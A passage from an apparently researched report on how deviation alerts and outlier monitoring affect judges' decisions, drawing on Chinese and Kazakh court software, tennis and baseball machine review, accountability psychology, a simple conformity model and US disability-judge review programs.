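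Judges also have less time to defend an unusual decision. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that each judge in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The city's court credits a system based on specialized language models that covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation. With 2,000 working hours a year, a judge would have had about four hours per case in 2024 and 2.7 hours in 2025. An hour spent justifying an unusual decision would have taken up a quarter of that time in 2024 and more than a third in 2025. The software may save enough routine work to make up for this, but judges whose targets have risen with its speed may still feel they can't spare the hour.

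The Shenzhen court says that dozens more cities will get the system. Zheng describes it as an assistant and does not mention deviation alerts, so the expansion is not evidence that monitoring is spreading. It could still reduce the differences between provinces if every city gets Shenzhen's version, because judges in very different places may then start from similar drafts, even though the 2020 rules let them look for norms within their own province. Versions that draw on each city's local judgments would tend to reproduce local standards instead.

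### Have sentences changed?

Two studies indicate how much sentencing disparity there is for these tools to reduce. Gong, Wang and Li, in *Sentencing Disparities in Corruption Cases in China*, analysed 7,304 judgments from 2014 and 2015 and found considerable inconsistency. But for more ordinary crimes, differences between judges seem to account for a fairly small part of the variation. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that which judge heard the case explained between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice, and only a few deviated markedly.

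If, for example, sentences for an offence have a standard deviation of 10 months and judges account for 5% to 11% of the variance, the differences between judges have a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 to 3.3 months. Making every judge apply the same average standard would reduce the overall spread from 10 months to about 9.4 at best. Alerts could reduce it further if they also made each judge more consistent from case to case. For a defendant who gets one of the few extreme judges, the difference may be much larger than three months.

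Wu proposes correcting only judges who deviate markedly from the norm, especially those who do so across several offences. This would spare most judges constant alerts. Like other checks on a judge's whole record, it would also single out a judge who applies a belief in rehabilitation to thieves and fraudsters alike.

Jiang and Sun found that legally relevant factors, such as the seriousness of the crimes, explained most of the regional differences in sentencing, and that judges' discretion had limited influence. They used Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which separates the effect of having different cases from the effect of treating the same cases differently. Suppose the average sentence is 30 months in one province and 24 in another. If judges in the lenient province would give the harsh province's cases an average of 29 months, different cases explain five months of the gap and different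 treatment explains one. Judges in richer regions did treat the same sum of money as less serious, which may be sensible because losing 5,000 yuan hurts a poor family more.

*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a neural network that predicts sentences from 460,486 published judgments and flags those that are unusually light or heavy. Legal experts then checked whether the software was right about two of the flagged cases, which is far too few to estimate how often such flags are correct. The hospital researchers had physicians review hundreds of cases.

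The closest thing to a measured effect comes from the Shanghai prosecutors' tool, which advises prosecutors and does not flag judges' decisions. Judges accepted recommendations made with AI support about ten percentage points more often than those made without it, and the European Chinese Law Research Hub reports that AI-assisted cases took 23% less time. If prosecutors tended to use the tool for simpler cases, that could explain part of both results.

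None of these studies isolates the effect of alerts on judges. Published judgments show only the final sentence, so if a judge raises a draft sentence from eighteen months to three years after an alert, readers can't see the change. A court that runs the software could keep the draft, the alert and the final sentence, then measure how often flagged drafts change, in which direction and by how much. Court authorities could also introduce the alerts in some courts a year earlier than in others and compare the results. Both approaches would be inexpensive and would answer much of what is now guesswork.

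### Kazakhstan's anomaly service

Kazakhstan's judiciary has a service called Digital Judicial Analytics. In *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, Aslambek Mergaliyev, the chairman of the country's Supreme Court, explains that it can compare decisions, identify anomalies and predict the outcomes of civil cases. The service draws on more than 15 million final decisions in machine-readable form. Judges can search for similar cases, see how closely a decision matches the text of a claim, and check what happened on appeal.

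Sources disagree about when Kazakhstan's system started. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026) says that judges have used it since 2022, while Mergaliyev says it went into commercial operation in December 2023. Both may be right if judges tried it out before the official launch. Anyone comparing decisions before and after the launch would first have to settle the date.

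What happens after the software finds an anomaly is more important, but neither source specifies how unusual a decision must be to get flagged or whether a judge's superiors are told. Only judges and court staff have access. The service is advisory if it only shows a judge that a planned decision would be unusual, but it is a monitoring system much like the Chinese ones if a court president receives a list of unusual decisions. Mergaliyev describes it as an aid to judges that helps ensure consistent practice, which fits the advisory reading better.

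A separate tool, Assistance to Judges, reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases and calculates how accurate and fair sentences are. According to a report cited by the Oxford Institute, using the tool led to a 20% fall in prosecutors' appeals against sentences between 2020 and 2024. The Institute's profile also says that public records do not yet show AI adoption in criminal proceedings similar to that in civil and administrative ones, so it is unclear how many judges use the tool.

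Even if the figure is correct, fewer appeals do not necessarily mean better sentences. Prosecutors usually appeal because they consider a sentence too lenient. If judges responded to the tool by adding six months to every sentence, prosecutors would have fewer reasons to appeal and defendants would have more. The statistic would still improve, because it counts only prosecutors' appeals.

The number of appeals can also fall because there are fewer cases. If prosecutors appealed 1,000 of 20,000 sentences in one year and 800 of 16,000 in another, the number of appeals would fall by 20% while the rate stayed at 5%. Prosecutors might also have changed their policy, or they might use similar software and expect the same sentence as the judge, in which case prosecutors and judges would agree more often even when the software is wrong. Better evidence would include appeals by the defence, the share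 of appeals that succeed, and a review of randomly chosen sentences by experts who do not know whether the judge used the tool.

### The official case and its critics

Caseload is the most convincing official reason for monitoring Chinese courts. Jia reports that cases rose from about 13 million in 2012 to more than 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew. Judges in the lowest courts closed 274 cases each in 2022. Courts cannot check that many judgments by hand, and Jia says mistakes often came to light only because a party petitioned or the public got angry. Software that catches a duplicated compensation order before it takes effect clearly helps. Heavy caseloads justify checking for slips, but they are little reason to question a sentence that a judge has thought about.

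Alerts may also help limit corruption. Suppose the norm for a crime is 36 months and the software flags any sentence more than 25% below it. A corrupt judge who might previously have sold a reduction of 18 months can now sell only nine without setting off an alert. An honest judge who thinks an 18-month sentence is right faces the same limit, but can explain why. Luo's summary does not report how often superiors accept such explanations.

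Critics concentrate on disparity as a reason for monitoring. Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at Like Judgments in Like Criminal Cases"), argues that no two cases are exactly the same, and that treating every difference in outcome as an injustice condemns some reasonable differences. Zhou's test for a reasonable difference is whether the punishment is still proportionate, which a deviance ratio cannot show. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A Substantive Approach to Standardized Sentencing in the Age of AI"), adds that a precise prediction is not necessarily a just sentence, and fears that technical assistance may become technical control. Neither objection rules out monitoring. A court could use the software to find unusual sentences and apply Zhou's test to each, provided that its leaders had the time and did not treat the prediction as the right answer.

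### How far the findings apply elsewhere

Chinese judges work under superiors who strongly influence their careers, and Chinese courts have political as well as legal tasks. Papagianneas sees the supervision platforms partly as a way to protect routine cases from interference while still letting the party-state intervene when its interests are at stake. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues treat China as a warning that enthusiasm for governing by algorithm and attacks on judicial authority could coincide. A judge with secure tenure, whose court president cannot take away the case, can dismiss an alert far more easily. It would be rash to expect alerts to produce as much conformity in such a court as they may in China.

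Similar wording in official statements doesn't help much in comparing the systems, since Lim and Akdemir find the same problem with "transparency" and "fairness" as with "bias". A promise that humans stay in charge may mean that nobody can make a judge explain a departure from the norm, or only that the judge must sign the judgment.

But many legal decision-makers in democracies lack this kind of independence. An official who decides benefit claims has a manager, production targets and an annual review, and may be closer to a judge in Jiangsu than to one on a supreme court. Systems in any country will also produce wrong alerts, which somebody will have to spend time answering.

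Monitoring can also come from outside the court. The Blavatnik School's profile describes a pilot from December 2022 to June 2023 in which nine Chinese prosecutors' offices used software to search criminal judgments for possible errors and grounds for challenging them. Wherever prosecutors can appeal against sentences, they could run similar software on every judgment and challenge the unusually lenient ones, without any control over judges' careers. Judges who dislike being reversed would then have a reason to keep their sentences near the norm, even if their independence were secure in every other respect.

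## How people change their decisions when a machine checks them

Tennis records show much more about how machine checks change decisions than published judgments do, because judgments don't show what a judge would have done without an alert. Since 2006, players at many professional tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call, which a camera system called Hawk-Eye then checks. Hawk-Eye also records where the other balls land, so researchers can tell whether officials' first calls were right even when nobody challenged them.

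### Tennis officials changed which mistakes they made

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies 698 men's singles tennis matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye recorded the ball but players could not yet challenge calls. In the other 589, each player had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. Hawk-Eye calculates the ball's path from several camera views, with an average error of 3.6 mm, so it is closer to a measuring instrument than to today's AI. But once players could challenge calls, officials, like monitored judges, knew that a machine might contradict their decisions in front of people whose opinions mattered.

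Officials became more likely to call close balls "in" when a machine could review their calls. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed less than 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

The most likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more troublesome to reverse than a wrong "in" call. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally just wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay, which players can also argue about.

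Officials who only wanted fewer reversals should have shifted toward calling close balls "out" instead of "in". Among balls within 100 mm of the line, players got 33.8% of wrong "in" calls corrected but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Officials seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a reversal would be than about how often one happened. Their behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a public reversal, they tended to avoid repeating the same type of mistake on later close balls, and this shift was 8.9 points larger for each reversed "out" call than for each reversed "in" call.

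Review did not make officials noticeably careless. Their error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their error rate rose by 7.3 points on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, which are especially hard to judge.

The tournaments did not adopt review at random. Almost all the matches without it came earlier, so something else may have changed in the meantime, although a leading official of the period told the researchers that umpires' training and line judges' instructions had stayed the same. On its own, the rise in wrong "in" calls narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and chance could explain the fall in wrong "out" calls. The evidence for a difference between the two sides of the line is stronger. Errors on balls landing just outside the line rose by 14.5 points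 relative to errors on balls landing just inside it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the gap shrank to 10.2 points, which chance would produce about 15% of the time. The evidence for the direction of the shift is fairly convincing, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

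Alerts about judges' sentences may have similarly unequal consequences. If a lenient sentence that goes wrong ends up in the newspapers and a harsh one leads only to a letter from the defendant's lawyer, judges have a reason to sentence more harshly, even if the software flags both kinds of departure equally often.

A count of errors could hide such a shift. Of every 100 tennis balls near the line, officials wrongly called 5.6 in and 8.3 out before review, and 6.2 in and 6.3 out with review, so total errors fell. But Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' behaviour did more harm than good if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. That is unlikely in tennis. Criminal courts, however, traditionally regard convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so fewer total errors could still mean more injustice.

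### Baseball umpires moved towards the machine's strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. A pitch inside it is a strike, which helps the pitcher, and a pitch outside it is a ball, which helps the batter. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera-based system makes the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. In the 2026 season, players made 8,447 challenges, a little over four per game, and 53.6% of them overturned the umpire's call.

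The researchers measured where umpires placed the edge of the strike zone separately from how consistently they applied it. An umpire who always calls strikes up to an inch outside the zone has a generous standard but applies it consistently. In 2026 the umpires' edges moved closer to the automated zone than expected from the trend since 2015, especially at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter. Their consistency improved at about the same pace as before.

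The shift reduced some kinds of mistakes but not others. For the most common fastball, umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9% of pitches just outside the zone in 2015–2025 and 25.0% in 2026. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of these fastballs just inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of wrong calls just inside the zone rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

Single reversals had short-lived effects. After a reversal showed that an umpire's strike zone was too small at one edge, the umpire enlarged it there for the rest of the game. Umpires responded less to reversals showing that the zone was too large, and that response may have been chance. By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could detect neither response, though small lasting effects remain possible.

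Some of the shift may come from umpires learning a new rule, because the league changed the official definition of the strike zone in the same season that it put every umpire under the challenge system. The researchers adjusted for the new definition, but they had no group of umpires who worked with the new zone and without challenges. This makes it hard to conclude that the constant possibility of a challenge changed umpires more than individual corrections did.

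Some of the umpires' old habits weakened during the 2026 season of machine checks, and others survived. Their favouritism towards All-Star players declined, most clearly for batters. But they still called the largest strike zone when the pitcher was far behind in the count and the smallest when the batter was. In effect this favours whoever is behind, which has no basis in the rules. Umpires perhaps do it out of something like mercy, or perhaps because they expect certain pitches at certain moments.

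### How people adapt to an assessor

Umpires know what the cameras measure, but people assessed by an AI often have to guess what it will reward. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly in the setting of job or college applications. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a human, largely because they believed AI values analysis. In another study, people facing AI assessment also put less emphasis on creativity and on ethical and social considerations.

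Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers said that an AI would assess applicants first and a human would then decide, people presented themselves as more analytical than when only a human was to assess them, but less analytical than when only an AI was.

This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from applicants presenting themselves, not judges deciding cases. But a judge who also believes that algorithms ignore emotions and intuition may leave a defendant's remorse out of the written reasons and cite only factors that fit in a table. The court could correct this belief. The effect reversed when participants had to write down why an algorithm might be able to consider emotions and intuition.

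People may also write differently when a machine judges their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, telling some that ChatGPT would award the bonuses and others that a graduate student would. The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests more use of outside tools such as chatbots. Among captions of the same length, both the human graders and ChatGPT gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT.

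Grading every caption with AI cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the human graders cost $6,480. A court that asks judges to explain their departures would have a similar incentive to let software read the explanations. If judges responded like the caption writers, they would write longer, less careful explanations, and some would come from a chatbot. Superiors would then find it harder to recognize a serious reason for dissent.

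AI evaluation seems to affect people less when they have strong convictions. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) had 1,491 volunteers write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11–14% among volunteers with little commitment to the cause and had no effect on the strongly committed. Similarly, a judge with a settled belief in rehabilitation may keep acting on it, while a colleague only mildly inclined to leniency may stop making the effort.

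### When accountability produces conformity

Long before AI could assess anyone, psychologists studied how people behave when they must justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The answer depends heavily on the form of accountability. In an interview excerpt from the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher in the field says that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people think more self-critically.

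Whether people know what their audience thinks is especially important. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered in confidence. Others expected to defend their answers to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Participants who knew the other person's views tended to shift their own towards them, while those who did not know tended to think in more complex ways and anticipate objections. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after stating a position. Those who stated their position first spent most of their effort defending it.

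A deviation flag shows the judge exactly what sentence the audience expects, for example 36 months, and people conformed when they knew what their audience expected. If a superior asked for reasons without revealing the predicted sentence, the situation would be closer to the one that encouraged careful thought.

Judges may resist the first alerts more than later ones. An alert arrives after the judge has drafted the sentence, and people tend to defend a position they have already taken. But by the twentieth alert, a judge knows roughly what the software will predict before starting to write, and can adjust the sentence before becoming committed to it. A short trial could therefore underestimate how much judges will eventually conform.

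Experienced professionals also respond to their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, reports that accountability can lead managers to emphasize information that the people they answer to find acceptable, even when other information is more accurate.

It also matters whether superiors assess the result or the way the person reached it. The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes experimental research that favours assessing the process, but adds that this research has blind spots. The same alert can lead to either kind of accountability. An alert based on the length of a judge's sentence assesses the result, but a superior who then reads the judge's reasons with an open mind is assessing the process.

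### A simple model of conformity

Suppose a judge thinks the right sentence is x months, the reference norm is m months, and the judge has to choose an actual sentence, a. The judge dislikes going against his or her own judgment and also dislikes departing from the norm. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the judge chooses a to minimize

(a − x)² + λ(a − m)²

Here λ (lambda) is the cost of departing from the norm relative to the cost of ignoring one's own judgment. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

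a = (x + λm) / (1 + λ)

The remaining departure from the norm is

a − m = (x − m) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a judge favours 18 months when the norm is 36. With λ = 0, the judge ignores the norm and gives 18 months. With λ = 1, the departure from the norm halves, and the sentence is 27 months. With λ = 3, the departure shrinks to a quarter of its original size, and the sentence is 31.5 months.

If all judges face the same norm and the same λ, the variance of their sentences falls by a factor of (1 + λ)². For example, suppose half the judges in a court favour 18 months for a certain theft, half favour 36, and the norm is 27. At λ = 1 they give 22.5 and 31.5 months. The standard deviation falls from 9 months to 4.5, and the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the judges still disagree about theft as much as before.

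The formula, like a deviation flag, does not distinguish slips from principled dissent. It also assumes x stays fixed, but a judge who expects a check may read the file more carefully and change x for good reasons.

#### Pressure or persuasion

The same formula can describe a judge who feels no pressure. A judge who considers colleagues' usual sentence as reliable as his or her own judgment may sensibly average the two, which is what λ = 1 produces. A shift towards the norm therefore doesn't prove that monitoring has suppressed anything. To separate the two explanations, a court could show the norm to two groups of judges and tell only one group that their superiors will see it too. Any additional shift in that group would come from pressure.

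#### Thresholds and unequal costs

Actual alerts often have a threshold, which changes the prediction. Suppose the software flags any sentence below 27 months, and judges dislike answering an alert as much as moving eight months from the sentence they favour. A judge who favours 22 months will move to 27, because five months is less than eight. A judge who favours 18 would have to move nine months, and so keeps the sentence and answers the alert. Only the judges who disagree most strongly trigger alerts, because mild dissenters move into the normal range. A supervisor who looks only at the alerts may therefore conclude that judges are willing to dissent.

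The penalty for a departure may also depend on its direction, as it did for tennis officials. Suppose the norm is 36 months, one judge favours 18 and another favours 54. If λ is 2 for lenient departures and 0.5 for harsh ones, the judges give 30 and 48 months. Their average rises from 36 to 39. Monitoring has made sentences harsher as well as more alike, even though the norm is midway between the sentences the two judges favour.

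### Why advice has changed judges' decisions so little

Research on AI advice mostly doesn't show judges readily giving way to algorithms. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concluded that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods, such as adding up points for previous convictions, rather than machine learning.

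The first randomized trial in a real court (sample of 1,891) found no significant effect on judges' error rates. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of influence because they would often have made the same decision anyway. Other studies found that judges frequently overrode the advice. In Virginia, its influence declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions to the tool. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, although judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

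Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a narrower question in Kentucky and found a much larger effect. Judges there could already see a risk score when they decided whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, meaning those who scored up to 13 on a scale that ran to 24 (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides*). The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off.

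The two findings about Kentucky are compatible because Albright measured whether judges demanded money, while the American Constitution Society looked at incarceration. A defendant who can pay goes home either way, so a lenient decision does not necessarily keep someone out of jail.

Albright's study is particularly useful for telling pressure from persuasion. The risk score did not change in June 2011, and Albright corrected for judges who might have ignored it earlier. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without an algorithm. The recommendation probably offered them protection, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Albright calls this "reputational cover" in an earlier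 version of the paper (2024).

Following a machine's recommendation can protect decision-makers from blame, which matters more to them when other people are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were rearrested before trial.

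### Why monitoring may be stronger than advice

A judge can ignore private advice without anyone noticing, so λ may be close to zero. Under monitoring, someone else learns when a judge departs from the norm, and the judge has to defend the decision. Following the norm still protects the judge from blame. Albright draws a similar contrast with the tennis research, where public correction by a machine makes the consequences of a mistake worse for the person who made it. Recommendations can reduce those consequences for the person who follows them.

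Monitoring can also affect decisions that nobody checks. Tennis players challenged calls on only about 2.6% of points, but officials made every close call knowing a challenge was possible. Similarly, a judge may raise a sentence before the software checks a draft, so counting the drafts judges change after an alert would understate the effect.

All this makes the weak effects of advice less reassuring. But judges may not respond to alerts as strongly as officials responded to Hawk-Eye. Hawk-Eye is almost always right, so an official who loses a challenge has little basis for disputing the result, whereas a judge can often point to something in the file that the software missed. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best to other highly accurate systems.

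### What tennis cannot show about sentencing

Hawk-Eye can measure whether a tennis ball landed in or out, but no comparable measurement shows whether a criminal sentence is just. Bail decisions fall in between, because a court can observe whether a released defendant returns but not whether a jailed one would have. Even a perfect prediction would not settle how much freedom to give up for how much safety. Almog and colleagues make a similar point in explaining why they chose to study tennis.

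Sport therefore shows that people change their decisions when a machine may expose them, but it provides little evidence about principled dissent, because line calls are not moral questions. An official who defers to Hawk-Eye is usually accepting the correct call, whereas a judge who defers to a deviation flag may only be conforming to what other judges tend to do.

Tennis also shows why the choice of norm matters. Before review, officials called "in" only 42.8% of the balls that were in and landed within 20 mm of the line. Almog and colleagues link this bias towards "out" to known errors in how people see moving objects. Hawk-Eye could reveal those errors because it measured where the ball landed. If officials had been compared only with one another, their shared bias would have become part of the standard.

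## What oversight of statistical outliers did in US disability and immigration courts

Two US agencies have monitored their judges using ordinary statistics, without AI. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, did so in the early 1980s and again from about 2010. The Justice Department, which runs the immigration courts, announced in 2025 that it might examine judges with unusual records. These programs are the closest long-run evidence of what monitoring does, because the judges decided real claims, knew that superiors could compare them with colleagues, and have records going back decades. But both agencies looked at judges' overall records, so the programs are a poorer guide to the effects of alerts on single decisions.

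### The Bellmon Review

If a state agency refuses someone disability benefits, that person can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Social Security Administration, but it can dismiss them only for good cause, which it must prove before a separate board. A claimant who loses at the hearing can appeal to Social Security's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. Mistaken decisions to grant benefits usually stand, because the claimants who receive them have no reason to appeal.

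The Appeals Council used to catch such mistakes by reviewing every decision. It stopped in the mid-1970s, according to GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors. By 1980 Congress was worried that judges allowed so many claims and differed so much from one another, so it passed the Bellmon Amendment, which required the agency to start reviewing decisions again.

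The agency began in October 1981 with judges who allowed at least 70% of their claims. There were 106 of them, about 13% of all judges, and the Council was to review every claim they allowed (Green 1984, *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, the ruling in a lawsuit that the judges later brought). The agency had two sensible reasons for reviewing only allowances. A study had found more errors in the allowances of judges with high allowance rates, and denials were already reviewed whenever a claimant appealed. But the judges presented evidence of significant problems with denials that nobody had appealed. An internal working group and the agency's own lawyers had advised including some denials, but Louis Hays, the official in charge, decided against it.

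To get off the list, a judge needed a low correction rate, the share of the judge's reviewed decisions in which the Council stepped in on its own initiative. The target was originally 5% for three months in a row, but the agency soon relaxed it to roughly the rate in a random sample of all judges' decisions. In April 1982 the agency also began choosing judges by correction rate instead of allowance rate. This was an improvement because the new measure counted what the Council considered errors rather than how often a judge granted benefits.

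Judges could still get off the list by denying close claims. Suppose a judge hears 50 claims a month and allows 40, of which 30 are clear and 10 are close (invented figures). If the Council corrects 2% of the clear allowances and 30% of the close ones, it corrects 3.6 allowances a month, or 9%. If the judge starts denying all the close claims, the correction rate falls to 2% and the judge gets off the list. The allowance rate also drops, from 80% to 60%. The judge hasn't become any better at deciding close claims, and some of the ten people denied each month may well be entitled to benefits.

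One judge, Ainsworth Brown, testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication" to protect himself and the record. This could mean denying close claims, but it could also mean writing fuller reasons for the same decisions, which would have been a good result. Hays had also told the judges that the agency would consider "other steps" if their performance did not improve. They understandably took this as a threat of disciplinary charges, although Hays denied meaning it that way.

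### Two judges in Fort Smith

A separate review in Fort Smith, Arkansas, shows how hard it can be to tell correction from pressure. The hearing office there allowed about 90% of claims, and the agency sent two of the office's judges, Jerry Thomasson and Francis Mayhue, to headquarters for training. Both testified that a trainer told them they could escape scrutiny only by lowering their allowance rates to the national average of 45–55%. The trainer testified that he had only stated the average when Mayhue asked for it.

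These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the average had become a target whether or not the trainer intended it. A judge who is under review for allowing 90% of claims, and who learns that colleagues allow about half, can work out, without being told, that allowing fewer would end the review.

But the agency also had good reason to worry about the decisions themselves. The trainer testified that Thomasson had said he did not read the agency's regulations. Mayhue had been relying on court rulings that conflicted with the regulations or predated some of them. A senior official said Mayhue's decisions improved markedly during the review. Green concluded that the agency was genuinely concerned about the quality of Thomasson's decisions, not his allowance rate.

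More broadly, relying on federal court rulings could worsen a judge's correction rate. The agency followed the Supreme Court but did not accept every lower federal court ruling as binding on its other cases, a policy it defended as a way to apply the same rules across the country. The judges pointed out that the Council could therefore count an allowance as an error even if a federal court would have upheld it. Yet their job description told them to take federal court decisions into account.

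### How the lawsuit ended

The judges' association sued, arguing that the program was meant to make judges allow fewer claims. Hays replied that the agency only wanted accurate and consistent decisions, and that allowance rates might fall as a side effect. But his own performance plan had included lower allowance rates as a goal, and in one memorandum he had called a decline in them "good news".

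Green found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to pressure. But she thought it was common sense that the pressure might have influenced some close cases, especially where finding a disability depended on subjective factors. She called the original targeting of judges with high allowance rates "of dubious legality", and concluded that the agency's fixation on those rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". In her view, this violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, which protects these judges' independence, even if it broke no specific provision.

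Green nevertheless ruled for the government and dismissed the judges' case. In June 1984, under a new associate commissioner, the agency had stopped singling out individual judges and announced more reviews of random samples, and Green saw no need for an injunction against a practice that had ended. Her ruling did not ban the monitoring of outliers, but she wrote that the judges had achieved considerable success in changing the agency's practices.

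This success also made judges' errors harder to correct. GAO found that the agency dropped its plans to counsel judges using review results and in 1986 stopped reporting individual results. Analysts continued to review thousands of decisions, but nobody summarized their findings or used them to tell judges which mistakes were common. A judge who misunderstood a regulation could therefore go on misapplying it for years.

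### Did the review lower allowance rates?

Judges allowed 61.8% of claims in 1981, 57.6% in 1982 and 54.5% in 1983. The rate began to recover in 1984, when the targeting ended, and reached 63.5% in 1988. We would expect this pattern if the targeting had frightened judges into denying claims and they relaxed when it ended, but GAO said it did not know whether the review had caused the changes.

The 106 judges could hardly have caused the whole decline. If they decided an average number of cases each, they would have had to cut their allowance rates by about 56 percentage points to lower the national rate by 7.3 points. Either many judges who were not on the list also became stricter, perhaps to stay off it, or other factors lowered the rate. GAO mentions the economy, new medical criteria, changes in how many claims the state agencies refused, and major legislation between 1981 and 1985. The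 recovery may also have had another cause. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand note in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Targeting and Employment*, a set of slides about later reforms, that a political backlash in 1984 led to broader eligibility, including for people with mental impairments. Under broader rules, even judges who had never felt any pressure would have allowed more claims.

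The agency saw signs of success because the correction rates of the targeted judges and the random sample had moved closer together. Regression to the mean would produce some of this convergence without any change in behaviour. Denying close claims would also produce it.

GAO also followed 5,860 allowances that the agency had picked at random for review in 1985. The Council reversed 231 of them and sent 298 back for another decision. Claimants took 136 of the reversals to court, where judges upheld only 12, overturned 59 and returned 64 for further consideration, with one still pending. Claimants presumably appealed the reversals they had the best chance of overturning, so the courts might have upheld more of the rest. Even so, more than 80% of the people whose allowances the Council had reversed or sent back eventually got benefits, so the standard used to decide which judges were accurate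 was often unreliable.

### A second attempt after 2010

The agency returned to monitoring outliers about 25 years later, with much better data. Between 2009 and 2011 its analysts used structured records of decisions to find common mistakes and identify judges who allowed or denied an unusually high share of claims. The problem became public in May 2011, when the *Wall Street Journal* profiled a judge who allowed nearly every claim and heard a disproportionate number of cases from one lawyer. Congress held a hearing two months later.

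*Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) describes three measures that followed. The agency retrained its judges in how to apply its policies. It gave them software called "How MI Doing?" to compare their work with that of others. It also conducted "focused reviews" of outliers, in which reviewers read an average of 99 of a judge's past decisions and gave feedback.

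The agency seems to have learned from the 1980s. Its early monitoring system combined several warning signs, such as the number of decisions, the share made without a hearing and how often the same lawyers appeared. A high or low allowance rate alone was not enough for a focused review (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report*, 2017). Reviewers read decisions that the agency had already carried out, so the reviews did not delay payments to claimants. Seven of the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates in 2023 had had a focused review, as had five of the 12 with the lowest (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates*, 2025).

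#### Why fewer claimants won

The share of claims allowed at hearings fell by 22 percentage points between 2007 and 2015. Hoynes and colleagues analysed about four million decisions from this period to find out how much of the fall came from the reforms. They could separate the effects of judges from those of claimants because the agency normally assigns cases to judges at random within an office.

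The reforms, including the hiring of new judges, explain 6.2 to 8.0 points of the fall, or 28–36% of it. The researchers' later slides give the same range. Changes in claimants' characteristics and in the economy explain very little.

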